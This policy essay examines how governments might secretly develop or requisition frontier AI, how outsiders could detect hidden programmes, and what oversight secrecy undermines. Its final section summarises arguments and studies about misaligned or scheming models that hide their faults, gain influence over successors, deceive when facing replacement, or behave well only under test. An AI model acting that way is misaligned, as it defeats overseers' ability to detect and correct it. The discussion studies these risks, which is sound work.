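The government would normally need a company's agreement to keep the company's model secret. A contract could give the government control of the work, and officials could then classify it and require the staff to get clearances. Hundreds of employees might know that the model existed because they had helped train it, but far fewer would need to know what it could do. The public would see a postponed launch or a smaller model than expected. Companies delay and cancel models for many ordinary reasons, so neither would be strong evidence of a secret programme.

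If a company refused, officials might turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic share its technology, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company*. He used supply-chain laws against the company instead, so it remains unclear whether the act would let him demand a model's weights, or a version trained to refuse less. President Biden had used it more modestly in 2023, to make companies report their largest training runs, but Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. If a company fought a demand in court, the case would probably also make the demand public.

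Officials may not need to go that far. Emil Michael of the Pentagon vowed in October to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company that wants federal contracts and freedom to sell abroad has good reason to accept a quiet request, such as the NSA's to pause cryptography research, even if no law requires it to.

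### Eighteen months at Corvane, an invented case

Corvane, its staff and its model are invented, and the case illustrates how a model could disappear from view. It is not a forecast.

In month 0 the American company Corvane finishes training a model called Corvane 9. Leila Moradi, who runs its safety tests, finds that the model can take control of communications satellites through flaws in their software. About 400 employees know that the model exists, and 30 know that it can take control of satellites.

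Corvane gives the NSA early access under the voluntary scheme. In month 1 officials ask it to delay the launch until satellite operators have fixed the flaws, and it agrees. Then military officers realise how useful the flaws would be in a war, and ask Corvane not to tell the operators after all.

In month 3 the Commerce Department tells Corvane in writing that it needs a licence before any foreign national can use the model. A third of its researchers are foreign, so the company moves the model to a locked building with a staff of 60. In month 4 it signs a contract to develop the model for the Pentagon. Officials can now classify the work, and by month 6 it is part of an unacknowledged programme. Moradi gets a clearance. Her deputy, a Canadian, moves to another team without being told why.

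Corvane releases a smaller model and says publicly that the larger one cost too much to run. Rivals doubt this because they know roughly how many chips Corvane bought. Two journalists write that the company is hiding something big, but journalists have made the same claim about most AI companies.

In month 9 another American company finishes a model of similar general ability. Its staff never test it on satellites, but NSA testers do in month 11, and officials ask that company to keep quiet too. In month 15 a Chinese company publishes the weights of a comparable model, and three students in Singapore use it to take over a retired weather satellite and post a video. The government admits to the programme in month 18, after a satellite operator sues.

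Corvane 9 was the only model known to be able to attack satellites for 11 months, and the secret lead lasted 15 months. Corvane could legally have announced its discovery before it signed the contract in month 4, but it stayed silent because it wanted the contract and good relations with officials. The rival's model probably had the same ability two months before anyone found out.

### Building a state laboratory

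A government that trained its own model would depend less on the companies, but it would need far more equipment and people. The 35,000 H100s in the earlier training example would cost about $1 billion. The Pentagon has hidden programmes of that size before, but a model trained on that many chips would probably not put it ahead. A million H100s would be hard to hide, because they would cost about $30 billion and draw roughly 1.4 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

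Researchers may be harder to get than chips. By one count, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are from China, and many could not get a clearance, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up before they would move to rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study on protecting model weights, replied that most staff could work normally, since only the small groups who handle the weights of the most powerful models would need the strictest security.

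Legally, a US government laboratory would mainly need money from Congress. Officials could use the Defense Production Act to get chips ahead of other customers. Besides the researchers, thousands of builders, suppliers and power company employees would know that a large site existed, though few of them would need to know its purpose.

The nearest real step is again in the June memorandum. Trump ordered a plan within 90 days for high-security computing centres to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", if Congress pays for them. He also ordered a reserve of outside AI experts for the government to call on. The memorandum allows agencies to develop AI internally, but it is mostly about buying companies' models faster. The new centres could run or retrain those models, so the plan is only weak evidence that officials intend to train a rival model.

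### China

A secret state project is easier to imagine in China, partly because outsiders can see less of what its government does. But the Communist Party has less need than the US government for a separate laboratory, because it could ask a company for its best model and expect to receive it. Since the mid-2010s the Chinese government has pursued military-civil fusion, a policy of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

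The Chinese military publishes many of its contracts. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024, and found that the winners included many private companies as well as state-owned arms makers. Some military tenders from 2025 mention models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download. These records suggest that China's armed forces, like the Pentagon, are adapting civilian technology. But an army wouldn't publish contracts for its most secret project, so the records can't rule one out.

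The supply of chips is a tighter limit. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive has called these controls the main obstacle to Chinese progress. According to *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), Chinese companies can make up some of the shortfall by using older chips in larger numbers. China is also adding power stations much faster than the United States.

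Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is rated at about four-fifths as many operations a second as an H100, so the earlier training example would need about 44,000 of them. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026. The Chinese state could therefore find enough chips for a run of that size. To match the largest American runs in secret, it would have to take a large share of the country's supply from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and those companies' public models would probably be worse as a result.

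Harris and Harris list several signs that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as a national priority. DeepSeek reportedly made some employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might be state secrets. Local officials phoned headhunters who had tried to recruit its staff and told them to stop. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for the AI industry, about $137 billion at the time. China might do all this to prepare a secret project, but it might also do it to help a valuable industry and keep foreigners from stealing its secrets. DeepSeek has also continued to give away models, including V4 in April 2026, so if V4 is its best work, the state has not kept it for itself.

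US officials reportedly believe that a huge military complex under construction near Beijing is a wartime command centre. Some people have speculated that it will house a secret AI project, but no public evidence connects it with AI. Harris and Harris also mention the complex, "Beijing Military City", in a passage about China's nuclear forces. They describe it as an underground refuge for the government, big enough to hold ten Pentagons, and do not connect it with AI.

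### Forecasts of a state takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that the US government will take charge of advanced AI. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and did not expect the military to employ all the researchers directly.

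He gave four main reasons. Companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and no private executive should command what would amount to the world's most powerful weapon. Competing companies would neglect safety, and only a government could manage the international crisis that would follow. He expected Washington to ignore the problem until a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, and then to react suddenly and clumsily.

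That part of the forecast has held up well. Mythos found and exploited flaws in every major operating system in spring 2026. About three weeks after Trump called off the signing ceremony in May, the government issued the order that led Anthropic to shut down two models. Intelligence officials have also gained influence. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy (AP, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group is due to report within 120 days on what role the government should play (Eastern Eye, *Trump’s AI power move*).

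But the companies have not merged or moved to a secure site, and they still compete fiercely. In September the heads of five of them and the president of OpenAI signed an accord at the White House that calls for risk assessments and outside reviews. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still more than a year away. However, the June memorandum undermines his argument about spies, because it directs agencies to help companies vet staff and protect data centres, which a government can do without owning the companies.

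In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project the highest priority for supplies, a power that rests on the Defense Production Act. Congress has not publicly created such a programme. The commission's project would have resembled the original Manhattan Project more in its spending than in its secrecy, because China would have known about it from press reports.

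Harris and Harris spent a year studying how such a project might work, interviewing more than 100 specialists. They concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee the project if any single department did. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run it well from day to day. The government would also find it hard to pay for the project. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris therefore proposed a partnership in which investors would pay for making AI more capable and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

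Harris and Harris also worried that officials did not know what the companies were building, and suspected that Chinese spies might know more. Officials have since gained better access through contract briefings, the NSA's testing and the June order. A loose partnership has emerged, without the single project or joint chain of command described in the report.

Critics of these proposals argue that a takeover would do harm. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it was civilian and public and spread its technology through the economy. They thought a secret project would concentrate power and make the public more suspicious, and that the knowledge behind modern AI had already spread too widely to keep secret. Adam Thierer objects in *The United States Must Reject Government Control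 of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that people have called for far-reaching political control during every major technological revolution.

Others think a military would not need to take over the AI industry. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers without owning the industries that make them. They buy what they need and keep the last few steps secret, such as how to turn a jet engine into a stealth bomber. If AI is similar, a military can buy a general model and hide only its own data and methods. This argument is weaker if the general model is itself dangerous, because anyone who stole the weights would then have most of the weapon.

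The companies' leaders disagree about how likely a government takeover is. In early 2026 Alex Karp of Palantir warned that companies would be nationalised if they threatened white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Altman said it might be better for the government to build AGI, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In June Trump said his team would look into giving the public a stake in AI companies, and Buntz notes that senior officials had reportedly discussed buying shares.

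A government can keep a model secret without owning the company that built it, since a wholly private company could withhold its best model at the NSA's request. Ownership would not by itself make AI secret either, because a partly state-owned company could still sell its best model to anyone. A full government takeover before 2029 looks unlikely on present evidence, but the government has already begun to control particular models, and that would be enough to keep one of them secret.

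### How long an ability could stay unique

How quickly AI companies catch up with one another gives a rough idea of how long a secret lead might last. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. In June 2026 OpenAI and US officials considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos, less than three months after Anthropic first gave Mythos to partners. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

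The secret lead is roughly the sum of two delays:

secret lead ≈ *g* + *d*

where *g* is the time the follower needs to catch up and *d* is the time from then until somebody reveals the ability. If *d* is one to three months, the measured gaps suggest these ranges:

| Who ends the lead | Time to catch up | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|
| Another American company that is free to publish | 0 to 3 months | 1 to 6 months |
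| A Chinese company, if all the American ones keep quiet | 4 to 14 months | 5 to 17 months |
| Nobody soon, because the ability needs secret data or interests only armies | Unknown | Possibly many years |

The measured gaps come from models that rivals could see and use. If a model were secret, rivals could not train on its answers and might not know that its abilities were possible, so they would probably take somewhat longer to catch up, although researchers do change jobs and take ideas with them. The gaps also describe general ability, and a rival might have a particular skill for months without testing for it, as in the Corvane case.

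It would be surprising if a secret programme had a lead of more than about a year and a half in generally capable models. A year and a half is much shorter than the 16 years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret, but a lead that long could still matter a great deal because models now improve so quickly.

### AI that speeds up AI research

These estimates assume that the leader and its followers progress at similar speeds. A secret model that was good at AI research could help to build its successor, and the lead would then grow. Suppose that the secret programme starts *g* months ahead, and that for the next *t* months it works at *s* times the ordinary pace while its closest rival works at *r* times that pace. The gap, measured in months of ordinary progress, becomes

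gap = *g* + (*s* − *r*) × *t*

At its own pace, the rival needs gap / *r* months to reach the point the programme has got to by then. Take a programme that starts four months ahead and works three times as fast as usual for six months:

- If the rival continues at the ordinary pace, the gap grows to 16 months.
- If the rival doubles its pace, it is ten months of ordinary progress behind, but it can cover them in five.
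- If the rival also triples its pace, it can catch up in about six weeks, sooner than if nobody had sped up at all.

A secret programme might pull ahead because its researchers would have a better AI assistant than anyone else. AI workers would also make secrecy easier. They can't resign or meet journalists, and their employer can record everything they do and erase what they remember. A project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few dozen people who knew its purpose. A company could pay for the work by selling weaker models, so the public would still see new products and might not suspect that the gap between public and secret models was growing.

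The counterargument is that rival companies have models nearly as good and use them in the same way. Research also takes chips, because researchers have to train models to test each idea. A small military programme with brilliant AI researchers and 20,000 chips could easily progress more slowly than a company with slightly worse researchers and a million chips. The programme would also lack ideas and criticism from outsiders who did not know about its work.

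So far the evidence favours the competition argument. Company insiders told Harris and Harris that by February 2025 AI was writing as much as half of the code at their companies. More than a year later, OpenAI still caught up with Mythos within three months. But writing code is only part of research, and faster automation could make catching up harder. The secret lead would be most likely to grow if the government reserved the leading company's model, left that company its chips and restricted its rivals' research. The NSA's requests for a pause covered only cryptography, but a similar request about AI research could slow the companies that agreed to it while a secret programme carried on.

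## What outsiders could detect

A secret AI programme needs ideas, data, people and chips, but only the chips take up much space. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) therefore considers AI research harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have looked for.

Most work on detection comes from researchers who want a treaty limiting AI and need to know whether anyone could catch a government breaking it. A method that exposed a treaty violation would usually expose a secret military programme too. But a treaty might give inspectors access that journalists and spies don't have.

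### Tracing the chips

Outsiders can count advanced AI chips fairly well because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

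Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. On their estimate, no hidden cluster could be larger than that, and in practice it would have to be smaller, because a cluster of that size would use so much electricity that somebody would notice it.

It is harder to find the chips than to find out who owns them. Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold about three million chips, or 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it as still expanding the search, so many of the other chips are probably unlocated because the search is unfinished. Governments can see more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US Commerce Department to remain able to see chip sales and intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing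 without other countries' help.

### What shows from above

Once Epoch AI knows about a data centre, it studies satellite images, building permits and company statements, according to its *Methodology*. Construction is the easiest stage to follow. Builders clear the ground, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof. Before the roof goes on, an image may show how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

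The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two cases in which images contradicted the official account. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35.

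In both cases, people already knew where to look. The federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads, or to tracking what happens in them once they are running.

The best clue visible from above is cooling equipment, because large AI data centres produce so much heat that much of this equipment has to stand outside or on the roof. Epoch AI counts and measures the fans to estimate how much power a site uses. The real cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, depending on how fast the fans turn. An image sometimes also shows that a site is running. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI judges one building operational from smears of colour on its cooling fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is taking the picture.

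Heat is visible too, but it doesn't show what the computers producing it are doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a bitcoin mining site in Texas, sharp enough to show where the heat escapes.

The clues fade as sites get smaller. The table uses figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
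|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | On only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² (for towers); the data centre needs about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | On hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | On 43% of US commercial buildings |

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish that small sites can't be detected, because a program that normally found half of them would miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10 MW threshold is based on this one open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able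 to find smaller sites.

They conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. This uncertainty is not evidence that such a site exists. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser judged that hiding a site on the seabed was comparatively unlikely, and that outsiders would have the best chance of spotting it while ships were building or servicing it.

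Electricity records can narrow the search. A power company would notice a steady demand of 10 MW, but between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably use that much, as do many smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use far more. An outsider also needs the power company's cooperation, which a foreign government is unlikely to get. A site that generates its own power would not appear fully in those records, though its generators may be visible from the air, as they were in Memphis.

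### What 10,000 chips could train

How much a hidden site matters depends on what it could do. Running at about 40% of their theoretical speed for a hundred days, 10,000 H100s could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

The programme's chips would draw 10 MW or somewhat more. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at 130 MW, while Teague and colleagues put it at 150 MW once the network equipment is included.

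In 2024 Meta used 16,384 H100s for 54 days to train the largest version of Llama 3. At the same 40% utilisation, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A site at the edge of what satellites can find could therefore repeat one of the largest training runs of 2024, and newer methods would produce a better model.

The hidden site would still be far behind the leading companies. They seldom publish how much computing their newest models took, so the size of their data centres is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents. If Google used all of them for a single model, they could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days, twenty times as many as the hidden site could. Some sites are larger. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was using 691 MW.

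The 10 MW threshold will allow larger models as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW. At that rate, 10 MW would support about 12,500.

Fine-tuning a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. One draft treaty from 2025 would ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train a finished model. A hundred H100s could reach that limit in 29 days, using about as much power as a mid-size business with a lot of refrigeration. Ruth Halloran's sonar team could work at that scale in a single container on a naval base, and analysts studying satellite images would have no reason to single it out.

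Some research on new methods needs even less computing power. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and a leading DeepSeek model took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a programme that wanted to use its discoveries to build a frontier model would eventually need a much bigger site.

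### Recognising training by its rhythm

A power meter can help show whether a data centre is training a model or running one for users. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all calculate, pause to exchange results and calculate again, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions have no shared schedule, so their demand fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

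Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether software could pick out this rhythm from a meter that the site's operator does not control. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or a network link slows down, so they borrowed a method that sonar operators use to follow a wandering tone:

1. The meter records the whole site's power at least twice a second.
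2. Software cuts five minutes of the recording into overlapping 16-second slices. For each slice it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies, compared with the typical strength across all of them.
3. It looks for the best path through the slices, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains points for strong frequencies and loses points for every jump between frequencies.
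4. It divides the path's total by the number of slices. If the result is above a threshold, the software reports a large training run.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. They then simulated 200 recordings with such a run and 200 without. Every simulated site had a few small training jobs in the background. The software detected at least 96% of the large runs, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% after moderate drift.

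A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would be unworkable by itself, because an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers combined the results over each day, aiming for one false alarm in a thousand days. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, they got three false alarms. They also tried several ways an operator might disguise a training run. Against the most effective disguise, the software detected 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

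The researchers simulated all the power recordings because they had no measurements from a real site with many chips. The software also detects a regular schedule, which some other work, such as processing a large batch of documents, has too. Kimpson and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from real hardware, an earlier experiment in which a probe on one chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy.

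The method needs a meter at the site, so it could help inspectors check a data centre that a government had declared, but it could not find a secret one. At a commercial data centre, it would constantly detect training without showing who the model was for.

### Researchers who go quiet

Georgy Flerov inferred the American bomb project after noticing that physics papers had stopped appearing, and an observer today could keep track of most of the people relevant to frontier AI. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to the field, and suggests that agencies watch hiring and interview researchers and the people close to them.

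When researchers stop publishing, it is weaker evidence of secret military work in AI than it was in nuclear physics, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret. A researcher who joins one and stops publishing may be doing ordinary commercial work. The 60 people who worked on the hypothetical Corvane 9 model would be 0.3% of a field of 20,000, and many of them would have published little beforehand.

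If a dozen specialists in the same narrow subject left different employers within a few months and none turned up at a new company, an observer could reasonably suspect a secret project and guess its subject. The observer still wouldn't know whether the project had succeeded. This clue will weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because a programme will need to recruit fewer specialists.

### How fast secrets leak

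People inside a programme may expose it deliberately or by accident. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance *L* that this happens within *t* years:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × *φ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. He estimated *p* from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His lowest estimate, about four in a million, comes from the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The highest, about 245 in a million, comes from a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI.

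With 500 insiders and the lowest value, *φ* is about 0.002, so the chance of exposure within five years is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. The table gives the other results.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest *p* | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 50,000 | 60% | 99% |

A programme as large as the Manhattan Project would therefore probably become public, but for a small one the formula is consistent with almost any outcome. The formula also has serious faults.

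Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes considered only secrets that failed. Including successful secrets would lower *p*, but nobody can count them. Another objection is that *p* is too low. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders to PRISM, deliberately choosing a high number to keep *p* low, but far fewer would have known in a compartmentalised organisation. If only 1,000 did, *p* would be thirty times higher, and a secret with 500 insiders would have a 26% chance of exposure in five years instead of 1%. Anyone using the formula has to count insiders as Grimes did, or the result means very little.

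The formula also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. The Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 leaks, and none of them exposed it to the American public. Hagen adds that experts and journalists often do not believe a leak, or cannot confirm it.

Readers criticised the mathematics within a week. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the economist Richard Tol pointed out that a statistician had published suitable methods in 1972. In one version of Grimes's model, where the people who know a secret gradually die, the chance that it has already come out rises and then falls, but such a chance can never fall. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk over time. The change makes no difference when the number of insiders is constant, as in the table. Both versions still imply that a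 secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year, because *φ* can never be more than 1.

### Adding up the chances

Several weak clues can together give a good chance of detection. If the clues are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes a programme is

1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ)

where each *d* is the chance that one particular clue does so. Take invented chances of 50% for satellite images, 30% for electricity records, 30% for chip sales and 20% for leaks. The programme stays hidden with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 20%, so outsiders have an 80% chance of finding it.

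The same facts about a programme affect several clues at once. A smaller site has less cooling equipment, uses less electricity, needs fewer chips and employs fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. The measurements are independent, but what they show depends partly on the size of the site.

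The effect can be large. Suppose half of all secret programmes build their own sites and the other half use part of a company's existing data centre.

| | Satellite images | Electricity | Chip sales | Leaks | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own site | 90% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 98% |
| Company's data centre | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 66% |

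Each clue is as good on average as before, but the overall chance of detection falls from 80% to 66%, and 97% of the programmes that stay hidden are in company data centres. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably real, so finding no clues is especially weak evidence against a secret project inside a publicly known building.

### Who is using the building

Outsiders who find a data centre can estimate how many chips it holds and, from that, the largest model it could have trained in a given time. They cannot tell whether anyone trained such a model, or what it can do. Two teams with the same chips may produce models of very different quality, and fine-tuning may give a model an unusual skill with very little computing.

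Epoch AI warns on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". Its entry for the Omaha site lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as speculative. Soviet planners relied on a similar ambiguity when they put weapons laboratories inside a medicines organisation.

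In the Corvane case, the company trained its model on chips it had bought openly, in a data centre whose location was public. When the work became secret, no new building went up and no extra chips arrived. The power company had no reason to notice a change, and a meter would have detected training there both before and after the work became secret. Outsiders could have seen only a cancelled launch and a few people changing jobs, unless someone who had used the model talked about what it could do.

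## Safety and oversight inside a secret programme

If outsiders cannot see a powerful AI system, only the people with access to it can find its faults. In the invented Corvane case, those people are 60 staff, some officials and perhaps a few members of Congress. They would have to judge whether the system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. They would also control whatever power it gave them.

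### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thinks such a group would probably miss the misalignment and could not be trusted with the power. His argument, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody may well build AGI before 2030. He means a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task.
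2. Its developers will keep it secret for months. They will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown, and they will need fewer people because AI will do much of the research.
3. A few dozen people will check whether the system is safe. An even smaller group of executives and officials will decide which of their worries to take seriously, and will hesitate to consult outsiders who might leak.
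4. Some faults make a system try to stop people from noticing or correcting them. Hurried, automated work will probably produce a few of these, and one could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its overseers.
5. The likeliest result is therefore a misaligned system that its overseers believe is safe.
6. If the system does obey them, a tiny group will hold unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might misuse it, for example by asking the system how to avoid a trial over their earlier reckless decisions.

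The premise about secrecy looks plausible. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic kept their cryptography discoveries quiet for some time with the government's help. The premise that a system could conceal its own faults matters most and is hardest to test. In simulations, some AI agents have deceived people when their goals conflicted or they faced replacement, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* cautions that this does not show that systems in ordinary use routinely do so.

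A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that openness would not spread power, because whoever sets the system's goals would hold it, and the president would probably take over if the developers went public. This is a serious objection to the hope that publicity would protect democracy, but it does not affect the argument that more people would find more faults.

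*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could lose control of an AI model before releasing it. The report, written for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, covers AI used only by its developer. Such a model may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public version. If the company unknowingly uses a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, for AI research, perhaps including safety research, the model could gain computing power and influence over its successors through its normal work. Automated research could also put the company far ahead of everyone else without the public or the government noticing.

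Stix and colleagues expect many of the same concerns to apply if companies merge with a state project, though they do not examine such projects. A military network cut off from the internet would make it harder for a model to escape. But the military might put the model in charge of weapons, and a fault could then kill people before anyone diagnosed it.

### What secrecy protects

The strongest reason to keep some things secret is to prevent theft. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a thief who copies a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Congress has told an NSA centre to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to Lawfare. But a developer can guard the weights without hiding the model's existence, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

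Secrecy can also deny rivals a shortcut, because a rival that knows an approach works can stop wasting money on the alternatives. Keeping Fermi's carbon measurement unpublished may have denied Germany such a shortcut. Kokotajlo used to find this argument persuasive. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would learn of an American AGI project anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

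That reply is more convincing about a project's existence than about its methods. Soviet leaders knew about the American bomb early but still gained time by stealing the details. The Manhattan Project was huge, while a programme of 60 people would give spies far fewer people to recruit. The reply is a good reason not to assume that a secret is safe from China, but it does little to justify publishing a training recipe.

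Temporary secrecy can limit misuse too. The limits on Mythos gave Anthropic's partners a chance to fix some software flaws before criminals had a similar tool. This works only if somebody tells the people who can fix the flaws about them. In the Corvane case, officers asked the company not to warn the satellite operators, so secrecy kept the satellites vulnerable.

Avoiding panic is a weaker reason for secrecy. A government can usually give a limited warning, as American officials did about the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. Officials who fear panic may also fear embarrassment, which is not a lawful reason to classify anything.

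Most of these benefits come from hiding weights, methods and particular flaws, while most of the dangers come from hiding a system's existence and test results from people who could check them. Kokotajlo's compromise reflects this distinction: the public would know what the best systems can do, and scientists could study them, but nobody outside would get the weights. But an ability can itself be sensitive, because if a programme announces that its model can take over satellites, every rival learns what to try.

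### Checking a model's goals

Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so testers mostly have to infer them from its behaviour. They need to try many situations, because a model may behave well in all the usual ones. Suppose that a model misbehaves in only one kind of situation, which one tester in 50 would think of trying. The chance that at least one of *n* testers finds the fault is

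1 − 0.98^*n*

This is 45% for 30 testers and 99% for 230. The formula assumes that testers think independently, but 30 people trained in the same office may all overlook the same thing. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could fool any number of testers.

Outside testers find problems that developers miss. In October 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. A secret programme could grant clearances to outside testers, but it would probably choose from a small group of people who already had them.

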